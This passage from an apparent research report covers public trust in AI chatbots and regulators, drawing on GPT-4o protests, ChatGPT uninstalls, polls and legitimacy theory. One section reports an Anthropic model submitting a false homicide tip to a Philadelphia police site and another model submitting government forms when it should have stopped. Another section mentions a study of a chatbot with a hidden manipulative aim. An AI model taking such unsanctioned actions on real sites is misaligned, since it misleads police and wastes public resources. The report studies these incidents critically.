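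Much of this was affection, which is different from believing what a model says. One comment collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described the model as "like a friend of my heart". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of this attachment in 27 per cent of 1,482 posts. Other protesters objected that the company had removed, without warning, a tool they needed for work, or had taken away a choice they were paying for. People make the same complaints about discontinued software that they never loved or especially trusted.

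Users also directed some of their disappointment at the newer models, which they called "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes that description. If it is right, some users missed a familiar manner and mistook its absence for a lack of care.

The protest was intense but small beside the number of people who use ChatGPT. Its 61,846 posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each. Posting declined after the model's retirement but had not stopped by the end of March. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's model. Since the hashtag attracted people who wanted the retired model back, the posts cannot show how many users cancelled their subscriptions or how the majority who did not post felt.

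### Leaving ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal

At the end of February 2026, Anthropic refused to go ahead with an agreement with the US Department of Defense, and OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the department's classified network. According to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026), which cites the analytics firm Sensor Tower, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent on 28 February from the day before. US downloads of Claude rose by 37 per cent on 27 February and by another 51 per cent the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose by 775 per cent.

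ChatGPT gave much the same answers on 28 February as on 27 February, so a sudden change in the model cannot explain why people left. The obvious candidate is their opinion of OpenAI. Of the three cases, this is the clearest evidence that a developer's conduct can change which model people use.

But the losses look smaller against ordinary use. The 295 per cent is a rise in one day's removals, not a share of ChatGPT's users. The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* reports that downloads of ChatGPT rose by 14 per cent on Friday 27 February. They then fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and by another 5 per cent on Sunday, which left Saturday's downloads about level with Thursday's and Sunday's about 6 per cent lower. Claude's daily US downloads overtook ChatGPT's for the first time that Saturday, but many people who wanted ChatGPT already had it. ContentGrip's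 *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* put ChatGPT's daily mobile users at 250.5 million worldwide despite the backlash.

The effect lasted at least a few days. According to Sensor Tower figures reproduced by the blog Mr Branding (2026), daily removals from 28 February to 3 March averaged three times the rate of the previous 30 days. Four days are too few to show whether people who left came back, or whether those who downloaded Claude kept using it.

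Users may also have left ChatGPT for reasons other than lost trust. Some may have joined the QuitGPT boycott to make a political point while still believing ChatGPT's answers, and others may have downloaded Claude because it was suddenly in the news. Attitudes to the government complicate the case further, since the company that gained users had turned the government down. The Department of Defense was a customer here rather than an AI regulator, but government approval may not raise trust in a chatbot among users drawn to a company because it defied the government.

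### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic disclosed this in October, along with a second incident in which a model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped.

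After an Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip, Philadelphia police directed their anger at the company. Anthropic notified them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports their complaint that nobody had told them for months. Although the model sent the tip, only the company could have reported it sooner. The police also spoke of "real victims, grieving families" in a statement quoted by Associated Press in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

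These reports describe the reaction of the police, who were not Claude's users. They include no figures on whether people used Claude less or thought worse of Anthropic afterwards, so the size and duration of any wider loss of trust are unknown. Such figures would also be hard to interpret, because Anderson describes the tip as the latest of several incidents in which AI models acted in unintended ways on real websites, and a fall in Claude's ratings in October could reflect any of them.

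The experiments give conflicting hints about how people would react. Manoli and colleagues' results suggest that readers would think worse of AI in general, including AI from Anthropic's rivals. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, a correction from a separate source left the chatbot's credibility damaged. Here Anthropic made the correction itself, so people may give it some credit for honesty and still doubt Claude, although the delay makes that credit harder to earn.

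A disclosure may be more likely to affect reliance when it is closer to the user's own situation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's aim than other participants' did, and they rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable. A report about a test on a police website doesn't cover the answer on a user's own screen, so a father who reads it may think worse of Anthropic and still ask Claude about insulin.

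### Do disappointed people blame themselves?

Luhmann expected people to question their own judgement only when they had knowingly chosen what let them down. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of reactions to three kinds of chatbot error, between 4 and 12 per cent put the error down to the user's own input or behaviour. Most people therefore seem to blame something other than the user, but these figures cover faults such as a badly worded question, whereas Luhmann was concerned with the decision to rely on something in the first place. After made-up answers, 15 per cent expected to change how they used AI, which is closer to the caution he expected of people who have lost trust.

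The Philadelphia police fit Luhmann's account easily, because they had never chosen to deal with Claude and so had no decision to regret. People who left ChatGPT in February 2026 partly fit it. They had an alternative and took it, as Luhmann expected of people whose trust has failed, but they seem to have blamed OpenAI for its deal rather than themselves for choosing ChatGPT.

The GPT-4o protesters are harder to classify. They mostly complained and stayed, which is how Luhmann thought people behave when they lose confidence in something they cannot leave. They could have switched to another company, but 28 per cent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said nothing else was as good, so leaving may not have felt like a real option to those users.

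The second withdrawal is a stricter test because anyone still relying on GPT-4o after August 2025 knew that OpenAI might remove it. By Luhmann's reasoning, these users should have felt some regret in February. Instead, there were more protests than ever, and none of Wu's eight topics concerns users' own decision to depend on the model. Regret may still have been common, since people who blame themselves have little reason to post under a campaign's hashtag.

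## Whom do people want to oversee AI, and do they trust those bodies?

Researchers who study AI failures have seldom measured trust in regulators, but pollsters often ask who should oversee AI. About two thirds of Americans want more AI regulation, and about two thirds have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If both figures are right, at least about a third of Americans must hold both views.

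### How strong the demand is

In October 2026, 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 per cent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but other pollsters have found much the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed in February and March said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), by Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California, reports that 76 per cent of 2,980 Americans asked a similar question in October thought the government was doing too little.

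In all three polls, majorities of both main parties wanted more regulation or thought there was too little. The share ranged from 74 to 86 per cent among Democrats and from 53 to 68 per cent among Republicans.

In the USC survey, 73 per cent of people who use AI every day thought the government was doing too little to regulate it, close to the 76 per cent of non-users who thought so. Most daily users evidently use AI without believing that officials have it under control, though they may still assume that somebody carries out a few basic checks.

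Respondents give up nothing by asking for more regulation, so these figures may overstate how much they care about it. Some questions do include a trade-off. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI, and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In a survey listed by Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly.

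AI is still a secondary issue for most Americans. When Navigator asked people to name the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, 21 per cent included AI. That was three times the share in December 2025 but far below the 61 per cent who named inflation and the cost of living.

### Which overseers people choose

People's answers about who should regulate AI depend heavily on how pollsters ask. The table compares the Navigator and Fox News polls with the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the full report on the 47-country survey.

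| Survey | How people answered | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator, US adults, October 2026 | Picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%; a new federal agency 33%; AI companies 21%; an international organisation 21%; none of those listed 17% |
| Fox News, US voters, December 2025 | Picked one overseer | The technology industry 28%; state governments 26%; Congress 24%; the president 11%; no regulation about 10% |
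| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 47 countries, 2024–25 | Agreed or disagreed with each arrangement | International law 76%; industry and government together 71%; government or existing regulators 69%; industry 65%; a dedicated, independent AI regulator 64% |

The 47-country figures add up to 345 per cent, so the average respondent approved of three or four of the five arrangements. They show that people will accept almost any overseer, but they are weak evidence of which single one people would choose. International law had the most support and the least opposition (9 per cent), while 18 per cent opposed regulation by the industry.

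Only 21 per cent of Americans in the Navigator poll picked an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations. Picking three bodies is a harder test of support than agreeing that something is a good idea. People may also have a low opinion of the United Nations and still want countries to agree on common rules.

The popularity of independent experts fits the high confidence that people in the 47 countries had in universities. But experts outside government and industry have no power to fine a company or withdraw its product. Suppose a panel of diabetes doctors found that a chatbot often fails to ask about earlier insulin doses. They could publish their findings, but only a law could make the developer fix the fault. People who choose independent experts may want them to test AI and someone else to enforce the rules.

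The 33 per cent who picked a new federal agency, which Navigator compared to the FDA, chose a body that does not exist, so it has no past failures or unpopular director for people to hold against it. Support might drop once a president appointed someone to run it.

In Fox News's poll, which did not offer independent experts as an option, the technology industry was the most common choice, at 28 per cent. Women and younger voters leaned towards letting the industry monitor itself, even though women and voters under 30 were also more likely than others to want slower development. They may have chosen the industry because it understands the technology, without having much faith in the companies' motives.

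Respondents also distinguished between parts of government. Only 11 per cent of voters wanted the president to regulate AI, less than half the share who chose Congress. In the Annenberg survey, 52 per cent wanted the federal government rather than the states to lead on AI regulation. When a pollster asks about confidence in "the government", some people probably think of the president and others of Congress or a federal agency.

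### The RAND survey

RAND, an American research organisation, asked 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 how important it was that a "responsible entity" should monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the results, weighted to represent the population. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent answered 6 or more, and 48 per cent gave the maximum of 10.

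The question gave the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples of a responsible entity, so someone who distrusts the government could answer 10 with a non-profit in mind. The word "responsible" also implies that the overseer will do its job, which many Americans doubt.

Sargent and colleagues then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents chose one answer from a list that included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership and no oversight. Among those who named an arrangement, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans see cooperative bodies as legitimate overseers, even though 72 per cent also rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10.

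However, operating a system is different from regulating it. The FDA, for example, regulates insulin pumps but does not make them. Someone who thinks that companies should run AI under tough government rules would probably have answered "private firms", and the survey would have counted this as a preference for private oversight. A low score for the government may also reflect doubts about its ability to run advanced software rather than its ability to regulate the companies that do. Sargent and colleagues asked who should run AI because they thought the public would find this easier to answer than questions about abstract plans for governing it.

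The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat it as no opinion, but it could also mean that people distrusted everyone on the list, which did not include independent experts or a non-profit organisation. Navigator's list did include independent experts, and only 17 per cent of its respondents trusted nobody on it, although they could pick three bodies instead of one.

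The researchers' statistical analysis gives some support to their reading. It estimates how people's other answers relate to the odds of choosing each arrangement over "none of the above". People who cared more about US leadership in AI were more likely to choose each named arrangement, as we would expect if those who chose none had thought less about the subject. But people with household incomes of $50,000 or more were also more likely than the poorest respondents to choose a partnership. Poorer people may have fewer opinions about AI governance, or less reason to expect any of these bodies to act for them.

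In the same analysis, people who considered monitoring AI more important tended to favour multinational oversight. For each extra point they gave to its importance, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23 per cent higher. The odds were 12 per cent higher for the US government and 9 per cent lower for private firms. People who were more worried about Chinese leadership in AI leaned towards the US government and American firms.

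### Why people who distrust the government still ask for rules

Bullock and colleagues' analysis of the 2023 AIMS survey shows how distrust and demand for oversight can go together. They measured support for slowing down AI by averaging people's agreement with three statements, including one in favour of government regulation that slows development. They estimated how this support varied with trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself. Each estimate holds the other two kinds of trust constant, along with age, sex, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI.

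Each standard deviation of extra trust in governments was associated with about a third of a point more support for slowing down AI on the survey's seven-point scale (0.23 standard deviations). Support was about four tenths of a point lower (0.27 standard deviations) for each standard deviation of extra trust in AI companies, and nearly six tenths lower (0.37) for the same increase in trust in AI. Bullock and colleagues found a similar pattern in support for banning some kinds of advanced AI, although trust in companies mattered less there.

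These estimates compare people who have the same level of trust in companies and the same level of trust in AI. They can mislead about the public as a whole, because Americans who distrust governments usually distrust companies and AI too. Before adjustment for trust in companies and AI, people who trusted governments less were more supportive of slowing AI down (r = −.28). Their distrust of the government made them warier of asking it to act, but their distrust of companies and AI increased their support for a slowdown by more than this reduced it.

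The 0.23 estimate is based partly on the two questions about governments' power to regulate, and it also reflects beliefs about that power more than trust. When Bullock and colleagues used only the trust question, the estimate fell to 0.09. Americans who want the government to act seem mostly to believe that it can, and many do not think especially well of it.

Support for slowing AI down was more strongly associated with perceived risk than with any kind of trust. When Bullock and colleagues added people's ratings of how dangerous AI is to their analysis, each standard deviation of extra perceived risk went with 0.49 standard deviations more support. The estimates for trust shrank to 0.16 for governments, −0.14 for companies and −0.18 for AI. These are correlations from 2023, and people may call AI dangerous partly because they already want the government to slow it down.

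The USC survey is consistent with this account. Seventy-one per cent of Americans said they did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society in developing data centres, and 59 per cent said the same of the national government. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin describe distrust of these companies as a key predictor of wanting regulation. The question was about data centres rather than AI models, but a similar choice arises with models. A person who trusts neither the companies nor the government may still prefer that the government restrain the companies than leave them alone.

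A simpler explanation is that people who give both answers have one complaint, that the government has neglected AI. It makes sense for them to doubt that it will regulate AI effectively and to want it to start. Their confidence could recover if it passed a strong law. People who distrust officials because they see them as corrupt or incompetent would be harder to win over, and the two groups cannot be separated in most polls.

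### How the parties changed places

Donald Trump, a Republican, replaced Joe Biden, a Democrat, as US president in January 2025. Gottfried and colleagues asked about confidence in AI regulation before and after the change. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who had little or no confidence, counting independents who lean towards a party as its supporters.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
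|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government. By 2026, Democrats were 13 points more likely to doubt it, a swing of 29 points. The parties' opinions of companies also moved in opposite directions, but by less than half as much. Gottfried and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the parties on companies in 2024 and a 12-point difference in 2026.

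Within about ten weeks of Trump's inauguration, Republicans had overtaken Democrats in trusting the United States to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) put that trust at 54 per cent among Republicans and 36 per cent among Democrats in March 2025. That was too soon for most people to have seen what the new administration's policy would achieve. Democrats may have expected looser rules, which would be a judgement about policy, or they may have distrusted anything run by the other party. Different levels of worry about AI are a less likely cause, because *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found that the parties had become about equally concerned.

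The reputations of AI companies have also split along party lines. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) covers the annual Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in America. OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Trump's embrace of the industry may have warmed some Republicans to AI companies and may have cooled Democrats towards them. If so, trust in developers depends partly on their relations with whoever is in power.

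Anthropic is an exception. Its scores among Republicans and Democrats differed by only one point, even though it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. It ranked 15th overall, and OpenAI ranked 68th. If people judged AI companies only by their standing with the president, we would expect Republicans to rate Anthropic much lower than Democrats do. Republicans may not have heard about the dispute, or they may have judged the company on other grounds.

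### Regulators or whoever holds office?

The swing between the parties suggests that many Americans who rate "the government" on AI are rating the current administration. The swing does not show up in national totals. Fox News (2026) reports that 63 per cent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI in January 2026, a share that had hardly changed since 2023. But 57 per cent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident, compared with 36 per cent of all voters.

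Party loyalty cannot explain most of the distrust, however. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 54 per cent of Democrats doubted the government's ability to regulate AI, and in 2026, under a Republican, 61 per cent of Republicans did. The change of president seems to have determined which party was more doubtful, but a larger share of the distrust persisted under both presidents. People may distrust government in general, or they may doubt its ability to keep up with AI in particular.

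AI regulation also divides Americans less than other policies do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat Trump defeated in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than him in eight areas. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans thought she would have done better. The 65-point gap was the smallest in the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Almost a quarter of respondents thought she would have done about the same on AI, the highest share for any area.

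Other countries show a similar link to politics. In most of the 25 countries that Pew surveyed in spring 2025, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI (Poushter and colleagues, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, a chapter of their 2025 report). In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. Europeans who supported right-wing populist parties were less likely than other Europeans to trust the EU and more likely to trust the United States. People who had a favourable overall view of any of the three generally trusted it to regulate AI.

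A regulator independent of the government might be better protected from these swings. People may prefer independent experts partly because they want an overseer that does not change with each election. None of these surveys followed opinions of one independent body through a change of government, so they cannot show whether independence would protect it.

### India and other countries with high trust

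In Pew's survey of 25 countries, trust in government regulation of AI was highest in India. There, 89 per cent of adults trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with a median of 55 per cent across all 25 countries, and 71 per cent had a lot of trust.

Fewer than half of Indian adults, however, had heard or read even a little about AI, so many of those who trusted India to regulate it were expressing confidence in their government to manage something they knew nothing about. This is the clearest sign in the surveys that a question about regulating AI can measure trust in the state while hardly reflecting views about AI.

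High trust did not lead Indians to demand more regulation. In the 47-country survey, India was the only country where a majority did not agree that AI regulation was needed, with 48 per cent in agreement compared with 86 per cent in Finland. Indians were also the most satisfied with existing rules, which 73 per cent considered adequate, and most thought there was already too much regulation. The two surveys reached different people. Pew interviewed a representative sample face to face, while the University of Melbourne and KPMG used an online panel, whose members are likely to know more about AI and to like it better.

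Attitudes to AI may explain why demand for regulation is so low in India. Fifty-five per cent of the Indian panel thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 32 per cent of the Finnish panel. In Bullock and colleagues' American data, people who trusted AI were less willing to slow it down, and the same may apply in India. People seem to ask for regulation when a technology worries them, whether or not they trust their government to provide it.

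Comparing the two surveys for four countries shows that trust in the regulator and satisfaction with the rules can diverge.

| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | Consider existing AI rules adequate (University of Melbourne and KPMG) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 73% |
| Israel | 72% | 36% |
| United States | 44% | 29% |
| Greece | 22% | 35% |

Israelis were almost as dissatisfied with the existing AI rules as Greeks, yet they were more than three times as likely to trust their country to regulate AI. An Israeli who holds both views presumably thinks the state could regulate AI well but has not done enough yet. Greeks trusted their country least of all, but they were slightly more satisfied with the existing rules than Americans were. They may have given more credit to the EU's AI Act than to their own government, although few people anywhere in the EU knew that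 a law on AI applied to them.

Enthusiasm for AI also seems to raise people's trust in those who regulate it. In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it, and in Greece the difference was 35 points. Greeks who are excited about AI probably know no more about their country's regulators than those who are worried about it. If enthusiasm for AI can raise trust in regulators, part of that trust may come from people's experience of the models.

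## What does low trust mean for the legitimacy of AI oversight?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, yet most doubt that their government can regulate it effectively. This doubt does not necessarily deprive an American AI regulator of legitimacy, which means either the right to make and enforce rules or the public's belief that a body has that right. People often accept the authority of bodies they think incompetent. A woman may find her tax office slow and muddled and still believe that she owes it the tax. She may also trust people who have no authority. If a panel of diabetes doctors condemned a chatbot, she might believe every word of their report without believing that they had the right to fine the company.

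### Authority and trust

*Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) defines legitimacy by its function, which is to make people feel obliged to comply with policies that go against their own interests, even when they could easily avoid punishment. Without that sense of obligation, a government would be ineffective unless it ran a police state. Scharpf concludes that a policy needs more legitimacy the greater the burden it puts on the people it affects. An official leaflet about chatbots needs hardly any, but an order withdrawing a chatbot that millions of people use needs a great deal. Users angry that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o could switch to another company's chatbot, but people who object to a regulator's order cannot switch to another regulator.

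Researchers disagree about whether trust is part of legitimacy. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, count both a sense of obligation to obey authorities and trust and confidence in them. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, treat the sense of obligation as legitimacy itself, and argue that it comes from the trustworthiness of the government and from procedural justice, meaning fairness in how authorities make decisions and treat people. On the first definition, a fall in trust is already a loss of legitimacy, while on the second it makes such a loss more likely, though fair treatment might make up for some of it. The second definition is more useful here because it allows for people who feel obliged to obey an authority they don't trust, such as someone who pays tax to an office she thinks is badly run.

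Polls on AI regulation mostly ask whether people trust or have confidence in the government. To measure legitimacy, a pollster could ask, "If a regulator withdrew a chatbot you use, and you thought the decision was wrong, would you still accept the regulator's right to make it?" Sargent and colleagues, who ran the RAND survey, warn that even technically sound rules may meet resistance if the public distrusts the bodies that apply them. This is plausible, but we can't infer from a low trust score how many people would resist.

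AI rules apply mostly to companies, and fines give them a reason to comply whatever they think of the regulator. The public's acceptance matters because voters choose the governments that fund regulators, and because users bear some of the burden when a regulator delays or withdraws a product.

### Public say, results and fair procedure

Scharpf identifies two main sources of legitimacy in modern democracies. Input legitimacy comes from the public's say in government, chiefly through elections, and output legitimacy comes from policies that solve people's problems. An AI law has input legitimacy if elected politicians passed it in response to what voters wanted. It has output legitimacy if, for example, it reduces the number of children hospitalized after a chatbot recommended too much insulin.

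Scharpf thinks that strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. Independent agencies such as central banks are consistent with this view. Nobody elects their leaders, but elected politicians normally set an agency's purpose and the means it may use, and they can overrule it or end its independence. An AI regulator could work in the same way, with experts judging whether a model is safe enough and a parliament deciding what the regulator should protect people from.

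Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds a third source, which she calls throughput legitimacy. It depends on how officials govern between the election and the result, including whether they answer for their decisions, work openly and efficiently, and consult the people affected. She argues that the three sources affect one another, for better or worse. For example, consultation might alert a regulator to a fault and so improve its results, while secrecy can make it hard for voters to judge the politicians in charge.

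Tyler and Mentovich study fairness as people experience it, including whether people had a chance to speak, whether the decision-maker was neutral, and whether officials treated them with respect and seemed trustworthy. A developer whose model fails a test would want a hearing and reasons for the decision, and a father who complains about a model's dangerous reply would want a response. Either might accept an unwelcome decision more readily if treated fairly.

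Low trust can mean several things. A Democrat who lost confidence in AI regulation when Donald Trump took office may dislike the policy she expects but still accept that he won the election. Someone who suspects that officials take instructions from AI companies has a more serious complaint, because she doubts that anyone is governing on her behalf.

### Should oversight aim to raise trust?

The European Union has treated public trust as a means of getting people to use AI. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, trace this idea to a 2020 European Commission white paper, which described a lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI. The Commission wanted rules that would give citizens the confidence to adopt it. Article 1 of the AI Act still includes the aim of promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy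 artificial intelligence".

The best argument for this aim is that people can lose a great deal by refusing something good. Suppose a reliable AI system could warn parents when a sleeping child's glucose was falling dangerously low. Parents who refused it because they distrusted AI in general would put their children at risk, and a regulator who could justifiably reassure them would prevent harm. Vaccines offer a precedent. According to the Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need*, trust in the approval process did as much to overcome reluctance about COVID-19 vaccines as trust in the vaccines themselves.

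Trust can rise without any improvement in safety. Laux and colleagues review an experiment in Japan in which telling people that a human remained involved raised the share who trusted an AI-assisted nursing-care plan over one made without AI. The reassurance would work even if the human approved every plan without reading it. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) cites a survey of human oversight policies which concluded that people are mostly unable to do the supervising these policies assign to them. A government that wanted only to raise trust could require a human supervisor and never find out whether the supervisor caught any mistakes.

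Low trust is also probably not holding AI back. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, trust in AI fell between 2022 and 2024 while its use at work rose. Officials who must both promote and police a technology have a conflict of interest. The Commission has said that it wants to make the public sector "a trailblazer for using AI", which could reduce public bodies' legitimacy. In an American experiment that Laux and colleagues describe, people trusted a human judge more than an algorithmic one and were less willing to take a case to court if an algorithm would decide it.

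### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that societies should want well-placed trust rather than simply more trust. AI researchers call a similar aim calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with how trustworthy its object is. In *Worthy of Trust?*, Maggetti and Busuioc (2025) warn that trying to maximise trust could produce "manufactured trust", which does not reflect how well a system works. Flanders and Nungsari say their later article bases calibrated trust on people's vulnerability, on accountability and on evidence that a system deserves trust.

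*Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Maggetti, 2026) distinguishes two mistakes that aiming for calibrated trust would correct. People may distrust a system that deserves trust, like the parents who refuse a reliable glucose alarm, or trust one that doesn't, like a father who follows a chatbot's dangerous advice. The need to correct both mistakes is the strongest reason to prefer calibrated trust as an aim. If a regulator publishes evidence that a popular chatbot gives unsafe advice, trust in AI may fall. The regulator would have failed if its job were to raise trust, but succeeded if its job were to make trust accurate.

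Laux and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the 2021 draft of the AI Act. They argue that the Commission equated a trustworthy system with one whose risks experts consider acceptable, and that it expected someone to make that judgment before the system went on sale. In their view, trustworthiness needs continual checks because a system and its uses can change after release. A developer may retrain a model months after an assessor approves it, and a hospital may start using it on patients unlike those in the original tests.

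The main difficulty is that users are poor at calibrating their trust, as the experiments on uncertainty and citations showed. According to Laux and colleagues, O'Neill's answer is that people who cannot assess the evidence themselves must rely on those who hold companies to account. That seems right, but the father then has to calibrate his trust in the checkers, and he knows even less about them than about the chatbot.

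Someone also has to decide what makes a system trustworthy, and experts and the public may disagree. Laux and colleagues describe a study in which people were more troubled when an algorithm failed to predict a crime than when it wrongly predicted one. Many legal systems instead treat punishing an innocent person as worse than letting a guilty one go. Stamboliev (2026), in *A Democratic View on Trustworthy AI*, argues that accuracy, safety and lawfulness are not enough in a democracy, and that oversight should also protect citizens' interests. Angel argues that technical definitions of trustworthiness are easy for auditors to apply but play down the power that companies have over the people who depend on them.

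### Building distrust into the rules

The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka thought democracies produce trust by planning for betrayal. They hold regular elections in case leaders misuse their power, divide that power among several institutions, and let citizens sue the state. According to Laux, Sztompka called this the "paradox of democracy", because rules based on distrust make trust less risky, like a kind of insurance. Laux gives the example of a jury, whose twelve members protect a trial in case one of them is corrupt.

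Laux reduces Sztompka's twelve democratic principles to six for the people who oversee AI:

- Those who appoint overseers should justify the arrangement, with evidence that the overseers can do the job.
- Auditors should change periodically, so that they don't come to depend on one client.
- Groups should make important decisions, because one person may be biased or corrupt.
- No single institution should have unlimited power over AI.
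- People whom a decision harms should be able to challenge it and hold someone responsible.
- The public should be able to see how oversight works and how well it performs.

The best argument for this approach is that it requires very little of users. The father doesn't have to know whether an auditor is honest if the rules make dishonesty difficult and give a second auditor a reason to expose it. It also suits the many Americans who distrust both companies and the government, since each can restrain the other.

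Institutionalised distrust is different from a distrustful public, which Laux does not recommend. A country can have suspicious citizens without effective checks, or strong checks that its citizens hardly think about, so low trust in a poll is not evidence that the country has built enough distrust into its institutions.

The main objection is that every check has drawbacks. Scharpf observes that safeguards against the abuse of power usually let more people block a decision, which makes it harder for a government to act. If a regulator needs a second opinion, a consultation and a court's approval before it can restrict a model, the developer may have replaced the model before the regulator finishes. Laux also acknowledges that his own principles can conflict. An auditor who is replaced every two years is harder to corrupt but has less time to learn how a company's systems work.

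Checks also protect people only if somebody uses them, and Laux and colleagues stress that the mere possibility of holding a company to account does not justify trust. Denmark's example suggests that trust in good institutions would not necessarily extend to AI. Institutionalised distrust is easier to justify as a way of making AI safer than as a way of making people feel confident about it. Of the three aims, safety also depends least on what the public knows or feels.

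### If users judge only the answer

Experiments suggest that people who rely on chatbots go largely by the answer in front of them. *Earned, Not Manufactured*, a 2026 paper, argues more broadly that users' trust in chatbots often comes from cognitive biases, human-like cues and design choices, which can create trust whether or not the chatbot meets any official standard. If so, a user whose government closed its AI regulator would notice no change in the chatbot that day and would keep consulting it.

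If people judge AI only by its answers, the number who use it would not show how good the oversight is. In the model that Alalawi and colleagues studied, regulators had a reason to enforce the rules when some users would abandon AI if regulators did not. Users who look only at the answers cannot exert that pressure, so regulators need other ways to discover their failures, such as their own tests, accident reports and outside critics.

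Regulators probably can't rely on complaints alone, because people have to recognise a mistake before they can report it. People may also be slower to complain about a machine. Laux and colleagues cite research in which discrimination by an algorithm caused less outrage than discrimination by a human. A regulator who waits for complaints could therefore underestimate how often AI systems treat people unfairly.

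Official approval could also reassure people without protecting them. This danger is probably small for experienced chatbot users, who can judge a chatbot by its past answers. Even for the investment adviser FinBot, which was new to its users, a certificate did not significantly increase trust. Approval is likely to matter more to people who have never used a system or cannot see its output, such as families whose benefits depend on a calculation inside a welfare office, because they may have almost no other evidence.

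Laux and colleagues explain how such approval could be worth little. Under the 2021 draft, many developers of high-risk systems could assess their own products. Those who used an outside assessor could choose which one and would pay its fee, so an assessor who wanted to be hired again would have a reason to be lenient. The public might still take a company's willingness to undergo outside review as a sign that it had nothing to hide.

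If users judge a chatbot by its answers, a regulator can protect them best by changing those answers. For example, it could require chatbots to ask about recent injections before suggesting an insulin dose, since Healey and colleagues found that models given this information rarely omitted the warning about insulin still in the body. This would protect even a father who distrusted the regulator or had never heard of it.

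People don't notice the accidents that a regulator prevents, so a good AI regulator may gain little legitimacy from its results. It would need to rely more on a clear mandate from elected politicians and on treating people fairly, so that it already has legitimacy when it has to withdraw something people like.

### The European Union's AI Act

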